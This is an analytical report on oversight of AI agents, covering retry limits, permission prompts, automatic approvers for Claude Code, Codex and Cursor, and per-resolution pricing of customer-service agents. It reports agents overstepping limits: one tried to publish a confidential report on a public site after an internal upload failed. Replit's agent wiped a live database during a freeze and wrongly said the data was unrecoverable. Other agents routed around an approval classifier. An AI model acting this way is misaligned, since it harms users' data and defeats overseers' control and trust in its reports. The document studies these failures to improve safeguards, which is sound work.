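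Suppose each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, regardless of earlier attempts. Without retries, 30% of tasks go to a person. With up to three attempts, the share falls to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. All tasks need a first attempt, 30% need a second and 9% need a third, so the average is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09, or 1.39 attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of a harmful side effect, the risk per task rises from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

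For every 1,000 tasks, the retries spare the reviewer 273 cases and cause about two more harmful side effects. If reviewing a case costs $5, the retries save $1,365. They pay for themselves as long as a harmful side effect costs less than $700 on average.

That $700 applies to every retry. Each one has a 70% chance of saving $5 and a 0.5% chance of doing harm, however many came before it. If the first retry is worthwhile, so is the hundredth, and the operator has no reason to set a limit.

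In practice, failures are rarely independent. LangChain's retry component waits about one second before the first retry and two before the second, so all three attempts fail in a one-minute outage unless the tool itself is slow. A missing permission or a misspelled file name would make every attempt fail, however many there were.

Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 tasks can never succeed, while each attempt at the other 800 succeeds 87.5% of the time. The first-attempt success rate is still 70%, so the operator initially sees no difference.

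| Attempts allowed | Tasks left for a person if failures are independent | Tasks left for a person if 200 tasks are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 213 |
| 3 | 27 | 202 |

The second retry now succeeds on only about 11 of the 213 tasks it repeats. It is worth making only if a harmful side effect costs less than about $51, compared with $292 for the first retry. The main argument for a retry limit is that after two failures, there is a 94% chance that the task is impossible, and further attempts add risk and delay when a person finds out.

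Retries also hide problems from anyone who counts only completed tasks. In the independent case, the agent completes 97.3% of its tasks, although 30% of them failed at first. If the tool used to succeed on 90% of attempts, the agent used to complete 99.9% of its tasks. First failures would then have tripled, while the completion rate fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Without retries, the reviewer would have seen the number of cases rise from 100 to 300 per 1,000 tasks and probably asked why.

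### Repeating an action and replacing it

A retry repeats an action that somebody may already have approved, while a substitute action serves the same goal but is new and has its own risks. LangChain advises developers to put the approval step outside the retry step, so that the reviewer answers once and the framework can repeat the approved call without asking again. This is reasonable for exact repeats if the call is safe to repeat.

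Approval of one action should not carry over to another action the agent substitutes for it. OpenAI's framework normally ties an approval to a single tool call, but the application can also record approval of a tool for the rest of the run, which covers later calls with different contents. A reviewer who approves an email to a colleague in this way also approves any email the agent later sends to a customer during that run. The approval persists even if the operator saves the run and resumes it another day.

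Anthropic describes a case from its own staff's use of Claude Code in which the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated approver blocked this and asked the user what to do. The example comes from an announcement promoting the approver and includes few details, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. It does show why the distinction between retries and fallbacks matters, since retrying the upload any number of times would have kept the report inside the company, while a single successful post to the public site would have exposed it.

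An agent that tries one route after another until something works will tend to end up on the route with the fewest controls. For example, if it fails to save a file to an internal drive that restricts who can write to it, it might upload the file to a public site that accepts files from almost anyone with an account. If a permission check caused the first failure, a successful substitute bypasses that check.

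Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that the danger often lies in a sequence of actions that are each permitted, so checking each action separately can miss it. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential report and to post to a public site, but doing both could leak the report. The proposed system therefore tracks the session and can revoke an agent's permission to send anything outside after it has read confidential material. A prototype of the decision-making component takes only microseconds per decision, but Tallam leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work.

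Advice on reliability can seem to recommend what Anthropic's agent did. *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists having no fallback as a common mistake because the agent then has to return an error or halt. It recommends falling back from the main tool to a second tool, then to a reduced mode, and finally to a person.

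However, the operator sets the order of the chain in advance and stores it in a central register of tools. Someone planning a fallback for the internal drive would presumably have chosen another internal drive. As with the drone's return route, a human still makes the decision, but earlier. The advice works well for outages, but if the first tool failed because the agent lacked permission, halting and returning an error is often correct.

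### The Replit database

The best-known case of an agent doing damage in this way happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which lets people create and host software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but according to his posts at the time, it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

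When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". The model generated that text after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command. But if the results did come back empty, the sequence resembles the failed upload. Something unexpected happened, and the agent attempted a repair when it should have stopped to ask. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and the restoration worked.

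The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the software did not enforce it. Anthropic warns of a related weakness in Claude Code, whose automated approver treats such instructions as limits on the agent. The approver can stop applying a limit when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for any limit that must hold. There is no evidence that Replit's agent lost the message, but an enforced rule would have protected the database either way.

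Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on a new feature could reach only test data. It also worked on a mode that lets the agent discuss and plan changes without making them. An approval prompt before every database command might also have saved Lemkin's data, since he was evidently paying attention. But separating the databases protects inattentive users too, without slowing the work.

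### Keeping a person informed without a pause

Retries are less risky if the actions are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a customer's credit to $50 is idempotent, while adding $50 is not. An agent may receive an error message even though the action took effect, because only the confirmation was lost. If that happens in a tenth of the 300 first failures in the example, the agent will repeat 30 tasks that it has already done. A common remedy is to give each request a unique identifier, so that the receiving system can recognise a duplicate and ignore it.

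Check-ins can also cause duplicate actions. When a LangGraph agent resumes after a pause, it reruns the current node from the beginning. If the node creates a refund record and then asks for approval, it will create a second record once the approval arrives. LangChain advises putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node. Duplicates can also occur when a reviewer answers several requests together and one answer is invalid. The tools with valid answers may run while their requests still appear pending, and a reviewer who answers those requests again runs the tools twice.

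An action can be idempotent and still harmful, such as deleting a database. The operator needs a way to undo actions like this, such as a backup taken just before the change or a holding area that keeps deleted files for 30 days, so that the reviewer can correct a mistake afterward. Tallam's proposed system could allow an action, deny it, pause it, escalate it, modify it, defer it until some condition holds, roll it back, or narrow the agent's permissions. Rolling back works for a database, but not for a confidential report that strangers have already downloaded. A pause is easiest to justify for actions that cannot be undone.

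Being able to undo a mistake also helps only if somebody notices it in time, so people need to be able to see failed attempts. AWS recommends monitoring each tool's success rate, delays and errors, and sending its owner a weekly report. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 300 first failures would need five hours. A summary would let them see in a minute or two that the tool now fails on 30% of attempts. It would not prevent any of those failures, but it might prompt someone to repair the tool.

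Google Cloud cautions that showing users tool errors without context may mislead them, since the agent may just be working through a problem. This is a good reason to send the errors to the operator's engineers instead of the customer, but the errors should still be kept. The framework should log them itself, because the agent's account may be wrong, as it was when Replit's agent said the data could not be recovered.

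Retry limits for individual tasks do not protect a service that many agents share. If 1,000 agents each make three attempts, a struggling service receives 3,000 calls. AWS recommends an automatic cutoff that blocks a tool when, for example, half its calls within 60 seconds fail or five in a row time out. After 30 seconds, the system tests whether the tool has recovered. A tool like the one in the retry example, which fails on only 30% of attempts, would seldom trip this cutoff, so the weekly report has to identify it.

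When a cutoff blocks a tool, every agent that depends on it moves to its next fallback at about the same time. If that fallback is a person, the operator faces the kind of surge that overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants in San Francisco. If the operator has not chosen a fallback, the agents may each look for their own way around the problem.

Under denial by default, the developer lists the actions an agent may take, and the framework refuses anything else without waiting for a person to approve it. Claude Code has a mode for automated jobs that works this way. It even refuses the tool the agent uses to ask its user questions, since nobody is there to answer. But the framework also refuses harmless actions the developer forgot to list, and an operator tired of incomplete jobs may widen the list until the framework blocks very little.

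The list can also leave gaps, since an agent without a publishing tool may still be able to publish a file from a general command line. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends separate limits on files, network access and identity, which apply whichever tool the agent uses. If a network limit had allowed only internal addresses, the agent in Anthropic's example could not have reached the public site. It would have had to leave the report unpublished and tell the user why, which lowers the completion rate but is what the user would have wanted.

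## Claude Code's move from permission prompts to automatic approval

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user to approve each shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) and each change to a file. An automated approver now makes most of those decisions. Anthropic argues that users had largely stopped reading the prompts, so software would catch more dangerous commands than they did. Its main evidence is a study of 1,053 paid testers.

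### Ways around the prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts.

Some users turned off almost all permission prompts with a Claude Code option that has the word "dangerously" in its name. In August Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began this way. Other users wrote allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same, since a Python script can also delete files. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all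 users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly half had in effect switched off the check for most of what the agent could do. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of all users had.

Users relied less on manual approval as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still overseeing the agent, by watching it and stepping in rather than approving each action. This is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical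 context or a correction, and none of the top five reasons listed was to stop a dangerous action.

Automatic approval also appears often in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 105 of them partly to missing or poorly informed user review. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the user saw a prompt that gave too little information (a few reports fall into both groups). A prompt to run a project's setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes well, because people seldom report runs that cause no damage.

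A safer way to reduce prompts is to run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving sandboxed commands automatically cut prompts by 84%. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to reach.

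### From an option to the default

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on one of its paid plans. The automated approver is a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic described auto mode as a compromise between answering every prompt and skipping every check, and still recommended using it in isolated environments.

Hall's *PSA* (2026) reports that auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. By November 12 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended jobs and sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. The new default therefore mainly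 affected people who had never changed the setting, including both those who read permission prompts carefully and those who approved everything.

On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The figures it had published to support the change cover only Claude Code, whose users mostly write software. People who use the other apps may be better or worse at judging what an agent proposes.

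### What the approver checks

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, except in a few protected locations, because the user can usually undo an edit through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands that change something and requests to websites, go to the classifier unless one of the user's own rules covers them. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, so a user who had approved all Python commands in advance now gets more checking than before.

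The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive justification cannot influence the verdict. It also withholds the contents of web pages and files, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Without this material, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If an agent proposes to cancel a job, for example, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

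The classifier's verdict depends on how much harm an action could do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic lists dozens of actions that the classifier blocks by default, including mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to a live system and sending sensitive data outside the organisation. A user can lift many of these blocks only by naming the specific danger. Permission to overwrite a shared history of code changes, for example, has no effect unless the user also says which branch. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

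The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about the actions the first has flagged. In Anthropic's March test on 10,000 real actions from its own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, about nine of the 52. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

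In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change may or may not mean that it can overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. A check-in lets the user authorise an action as well as catch errors, and without one the classifier has to infer whether the user has already given permission.

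### When control returns to a person

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and normally looks for a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. Users cannot change either limit. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

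Harmless work should rarely reach the limit by chance. If false alarms were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce three in a row about once in every 16 million actions. In practice, Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems, so a person can often help.

The limit gives weaker protection against an agent that keeps trying. If the agent attempts one dangerous route after another and the approver catches each with 83% probability, as in the March test, the chance that at least one gets through before the third block is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure could be lower, because the classifier has access to the earlier attempts, or higher, because the agent can learn from each refusal what to avoid.

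In an unattended run, nobody is there to take over when the agent reaches the limit on blocked actions. In March Anthropic said that Claude Code ended such a run at the limit, but now the agent continues. On the same assumptions, ten dangerous attempts would give an 84% chance that at least one succeeds. Letting the run continue saves a night's work when the blocks are false alarms, but it removes the only point at which repeated blocks would have stopped the agent.

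### The reported gains

Anthropic says Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, the self-driving company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in the morning. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and its engineering manager says they no longer have to monitor their agents for hours.

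Anthropic reports that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. These users chose the mode, and people who are keen on agents may already have been shipping more. Anthropic does not say whether it adjusted for this. More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. Some of the time that auto mode saves on permission prompts may therefore be lost waiting for review.

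Anthropic also benefits, at least where customers pay by use, because an agent that runs all night uses more computing. However, the company gave up some revenue when it stopped charging subscribers for the computing the classifier uses.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, with Claude Code asking for permission as usual. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked how auto mode would have handled the same commands.

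The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The approver blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Approver blocked the command | Approver allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the human or the software could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The software alone caught 937, so adding the human would have raised the catch rate by little more than half a percentage point. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that approval fatigue makes constant prompts unsafe, but pointed out that the automatic approver still let 11% of the commands through.

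The testers were also worse than usual at catching commands the approver missed. They refused six of the 116 commands it allowed, but would have refused about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been independent of the approver's. Perhaps some commands were harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. If both tend to fail on the same commands, a person is a less useful backup than the separate catch rates suggest.

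### How much of this is fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, which also agrees with laboratory work on vigilance. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through everything reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for part of the drop.

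Fatigue within the session explains little of the gap, since even fresh testers missed 83% of the commands. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, still less than a fifth of what the approver blocked.

Several other things could explain this. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and they may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Some had probably formed a habit of clicking yes in their own work. The prompts may also have been hard to read, since a typical one shows a raw command on a single line. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line summaries of code changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review.

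People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The group asked to approve or refuse each action individually let through 96 of 238 such actions and refused about 60%. The prompts were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Someone who refuses an action every few minutes has a reason to keep reading the prompts, whereas a developer might go weeks without seeing a command worth refusing.

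So 13.6% isn't a general limit on human attention. But Anthropic's comparison would still favor the automatic approver if developers working on their own projects did much better than the testers. They would have to be more than six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command to match its 89%. The rate in Yan's experiment was well below that, even though the conditions were much easier.

### What an approval rate can show

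The 97% approval rate, which Anthropic also cites as a sign that people click reflexively, is weak evidence on its own. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands and a reviewer who never looks would approve 100%, both higher than 97%. The automatic approver also approves more than people do, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the March test, yet no one treats its high approval rate as evidence that its checks are failing.

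If dangerous commands are that rare, most of the 3% that people refuse must be harmless commands refused for other reasons. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. The classifier checks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, so it will approve a safe command that takes the work in the wrong direction. In auto mode, users have to catch such mistakes by watching the agent or reading the finished work.

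Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for single actions. Part of the difference arises because sending a plan back with a correction is an ordinary step in planning. Still, the high rejection rate shows that users often read and object when asked about something they understand and care about.

The study compared the approver with a person who answers frequent, mostly trivial prompts, but did not test a person who answers a few well-chosen ones. Other research suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. Yan had a second group set standing rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet let through about 60% of the actions that went beyond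 the request, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different approval policies with an assumed rate of fatigue. When the simulated agent asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer triggered a prompt.

Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro had started to build a more selective system, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Suppose that ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous. If the system asked about every action, only one prompt in a thousand would concern a real danger. If it asked only about actions that the classifier would block, the figures from Anthropic's March test imply about 48 prompts, of which roughly one in six would concern a real danger. People would probably read 48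 prompts more carefully than 10,000.

But this person could only release actions that the software had already stopped, so the harm would come from a wrong "go ahead", as with the robotaxi waiting at the school bus in Austin. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would release about seven of the eight dangerous actions among the 48, and one who refused 60% would still release about three. In return, some forty harmless actions could proceed. Anthropic's choice to return most blocks to the agent is therefore reasonable on safety grounds, unless people become much more careful when they see fewer prompts, which nobody appears to have measured.

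### The flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison avoids the artificial setting by using real work from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

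These are shares of flagged sessions only. If the monitoring flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm per session would be higher in auto mode. Anthropic's announcement does not give the flagging rates.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional at the time, and some choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a company that makes software for small businesses, told Anthropic that he leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm even if manual review works well. In auto mode's favour, its sessions probably contain more actions because they run longer without stopping, so a lower rate of harm per session would mean an even lower rate per action.

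### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the same workarounds that Anthropic found. Users switched to a mode with no enforced limits, and a sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python". One user had permanently approved a command that started a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

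Codex relies more on a sandbox. The agent can act freely inside it, and Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond it. OpenAI stresses that Auto-review changes who answers these requests and leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of three.

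A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the retry goes back to the reviewer, which considers the user's approval but can refuse again if company policy doesn't allow an exception. An organisation can therefore prevent employees from approving certain actions. With Claude Code's manual prompts, the user made the final decision, subject to any rules the organisation had set.

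OpenAI measured how often Auto-review approved requests that users had already approved, and counted the result, 99.1%, in the system's favour. It did not report a comparison with people. The figure is a fair measure of convenience but a weak measure of judgment, because if users approve without reading, some of the 0.9% that Auto-review refused may be mistakes it was right to stop. On synthetic cases of agents overstepping, the system refused 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it provides no guarantees, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent or do the harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

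Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has also adopted an automatic reviewer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives the familiar reason that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Three competing vendors have reached the same solution, which suggests that the problem is real, but all three also sell agents that are worth more when they stop less often.

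An adversarial evaluation that Anthropic commissioned recorded no successful attacks on its newest models in auto mode, but an outside researcher later reported several in small samples, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Ambiguous requests

The approver does much worse when the danger is less obvious. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports the first independent evaluation of auto mode, run in April, soon after its launch. The researchers wrote 128 tasks that involved operating software systems. In each, the user's goal was clear, but the request did not fully specify the target, the extent of the change or its risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded what the user had authorised.

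Part of the reason is that many of these actions never reached the classifier. More than a third were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. In clean-up tasks, agents often found that the usual command was unavailable and edited the system's records directly, to the same effect. These edits bypassed the classifier, and auto mode missed 93% of the overreaching actions in these tasks. The agent inside Anthropic that turned to a public site after a failed upload had also found a way around an obstacle, but in that case the approver caught it. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

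| Evaluation | Actions tested | Share that the approver stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands shown to the testers | 89% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 83% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, on Codex | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | 90.3% |
| Ji and colleagues | Unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 19% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the type of work. Their numbers probably do not describe the current classifier, which Anthropic has changed since April. More recent independent evidence is scarce. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October comparison of approval systems, ran auto mode with one of OpenAI's models as the classifier, so it does not measure the product Anthropic ships.

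No one has tested people on these ambiguous tasks, but users ought to have an advantage because they already know what they meant, while the software has to infer it. Someone who asked it to delete old files can tell at a glance whether they meant to include a particular folder, provided that the prompt names the folder and they read it.

According to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. In its February study, Anthropic had described these questions as an important kind of oversight. It found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted an agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The study of 1,053 testers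 measured the loss of permission prompts but not the loss of clarifying questions, which people may well read more carefully because their answers affect the result they get.

### Manual review for high-stakes changes

Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each action, and that it was meant for people who would otherwise skip the checks or whose work did not justify the effort. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Auto mode has since become the default for everyone who has not chosen otherwise, including people who carefully review each action.

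The tester study supports this advice, but only for attentive people. The cost rule in the first section assumes that one action in a thousand is harmful and each question costs $1. On those figures, a reviewer like the average tester, who catches six commands in 1,053 that the approver misses, is worth the dollar only if a harmful action costs more than about $175,000. For a reviewer who catches 90% of what the approver misses, the threshold is about $10,000. Losing a company's live database could easily cost more than $10,000, and sometimes more than $175,000.

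Some customers already divide the work this way. The Gusto engineer checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. The manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each comment himself before it goes to a colleague. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

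Switching modes by hand depends on the user realising in time that the work has become dangerous. An agent that starts on a harmless bug at 10 p.m. may reach the live database at 3 a.m. The classifier blocks production changes by default, but it may wrongly treat one as approved by the user. Claude Code also lets users and administrators write rules that force a prompt for particular commands in auto mode, without bringing back all the other prompts. These rules match the command as written, so an agent that makes the same change through a script may not trigger the prompt.

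## Customer service agents paid by the resolved case

In customer service, several vendors charge for each case that their AI agent resolves, and they usually earn nothing if a person has to take over. Anthropic's income from Claude Code, by contrast, does not depend directly on whether a person steps in. The check-in in customer service is the handover, when the agent passes a conversation to the staff of the operator, the shop or bank that the customer contacted. The operator pays both the vendor and the staff.

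### Containment and resolution

Operators often judge an automated service by its containment rate, also called the deflection rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person. If 1,000 customers open a chat and 240 end up talking to staff, the containment rate is 76%, even if some of the other 760 gave up without getting help.

A resolution rate is meant to count only the problems that the software solved, but customers seldom say whether it solved theirs. In Gartner's *What Successful Organizations Get Right About Self-Service* (2024), customer service managers reported an average resolution rate of 41% for self-service. *Only 1 in 7 Customer Service Queries Resolved with Self-Service* (Fisher, 2024) describes another Gartner survey from that year, in which 5,728 customers said self-service had fully resolved 14% of their issues, and only 36% of those they called "very simple". The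 two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much companies exaggerate.

Both surveys also predate the current AI agents, which vendors say do much better. One of the most widely used is Fin, from the company formerly called Intercom. Salesforce (2026), which bought the company in September, puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76%. How good that rate is depends on what counts as a resolution.

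### What Fin charges for

Fin costs the operator $0.99 for most billable outcomes, with at most one charge per conversation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution is confirmed if the customer says the answer helped, and assumed if the customer receives an answer and leaves without asking for anything more. When Fin runs on another company's help desk, it records an assumed resolution after 24 hours of silence.

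| What happens | What the vendor earns |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves in silence, satisfied or not | $0.99 |
| The customer asks for a person, Fin asks for details first, and the customer goes quiet | $0.99 |
| Fin completes a procedure that the operator designed to end with a person | $0.99 |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | Nothing |
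| The customer asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration, and Fin hands over | Nothing |

The third case arises only if the operator has told Fin to collect information before a handover. It counts as a success even though the customer asked for a person and never reached one. This is odd, because the same page says there is no charge when a customer explicitly asks for a person.

Intercom has charged a fee for planned handovers since March 12, 2026. It explained that operators sometimes want Fin to gather the facts of a case, such as a transaction dispute, and leave the rest to staff. Intercom now earns as much from such a handover as from a resolution, so it has no financial reason to discourage one. The operator, however, pays $0.99 on top of the staff time, and would pay no fee under a general rule that sent every dispute straight to staff. The planned handover may still be worth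 the fee. Gartner (2023) found that smooth transitions save an average of four minutes of staff time because customers don't have to repeat themselves. At $30 an hour, four minutes of staff time costs $2.

Salesforce's Help Agent went on sale in July 2026 at $2 per resolution. Mansfield, who advises companies on software contracts, notes that the earlier price was $2 per conversation. Salesforce used to earn the same whether or not a person took over, but now it earns nothing if the customer asks for a person or gives negative feedback. This rewards Salesforce for building an agent that works, but it would also reward Salesforce for building one that discouraged customers from asking for a person.

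Vendors don't have to count a customer's silence as a resolution. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires that the answer be complete and that a second AI model judge the issue resolved by the conversation. Zendesk lets operators use categories that can label a conversation "undefined" instead of "resolved" when the customer drops out. But even an AI judge has access only to the conversation, so it can't verify that a promised refund arrived.

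### When the handover threshold moves

ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* puts the average cost of an inbound call at $7.20, 23% more than a web chat. A chat with a person therefore costs about $5.85, and an operator saves about $4.86 each time Fin resolves one instead.

The handover threshold determines how readily the agent passes a chat to a person. Suppose that out of 1,000 chats, a cautious setting passes 340 to staff and a persistent one passes 240, and that Fin bills for the rest.

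| | Cautious setting | Persistent setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fees | $653 | $752 | +$99 |
| Operator's staff costs | $1,989 | $1,404 | −$585 |
| Operator's total costs | $2,642 | $2,156 | −$486 |

Both companies gain from the persistent setting, and the operator gains about five times as much as the vendor. The fee gives the vendor a reason to make its agent persistent, but most of the pressure comes from the cost of staff and would exist however the vendor charged.

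Whether customers gain depends on what happens in the extra 100 chats. Suppose Fin solves 60 of them, the other 40 customers leave without saying anything, and Fin bills for all 100. If an unsolved problem costs a customer $20 in money and time, those 40 lose $800, which is more than the two companies' combined gain of $585, though the other 60 save some waiting. Most of the loss L in the first section's cost rule falls on customers, who have no say in the threshold.

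Some of the failures will also cost the operator money, but perhaps not enough to change its decision. If all 40 customers phone the next day, their calls cost $288, and the operator is still $198 better off. The persistent setting loses money only if at least 68 of the 100 customers phone. Fin cancels a charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a call to a separate phone line apparently doesn't count, so the vendor would keep its fee.

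Lost business could matter more. If four of the 40 customers went to a competitor and each had been worth $150 in future profit, the operator would lose $600 and should prefer the cautious setting. But that loss would appear in the sales figures months later, while the saving on staff would appear in the next monthly report.

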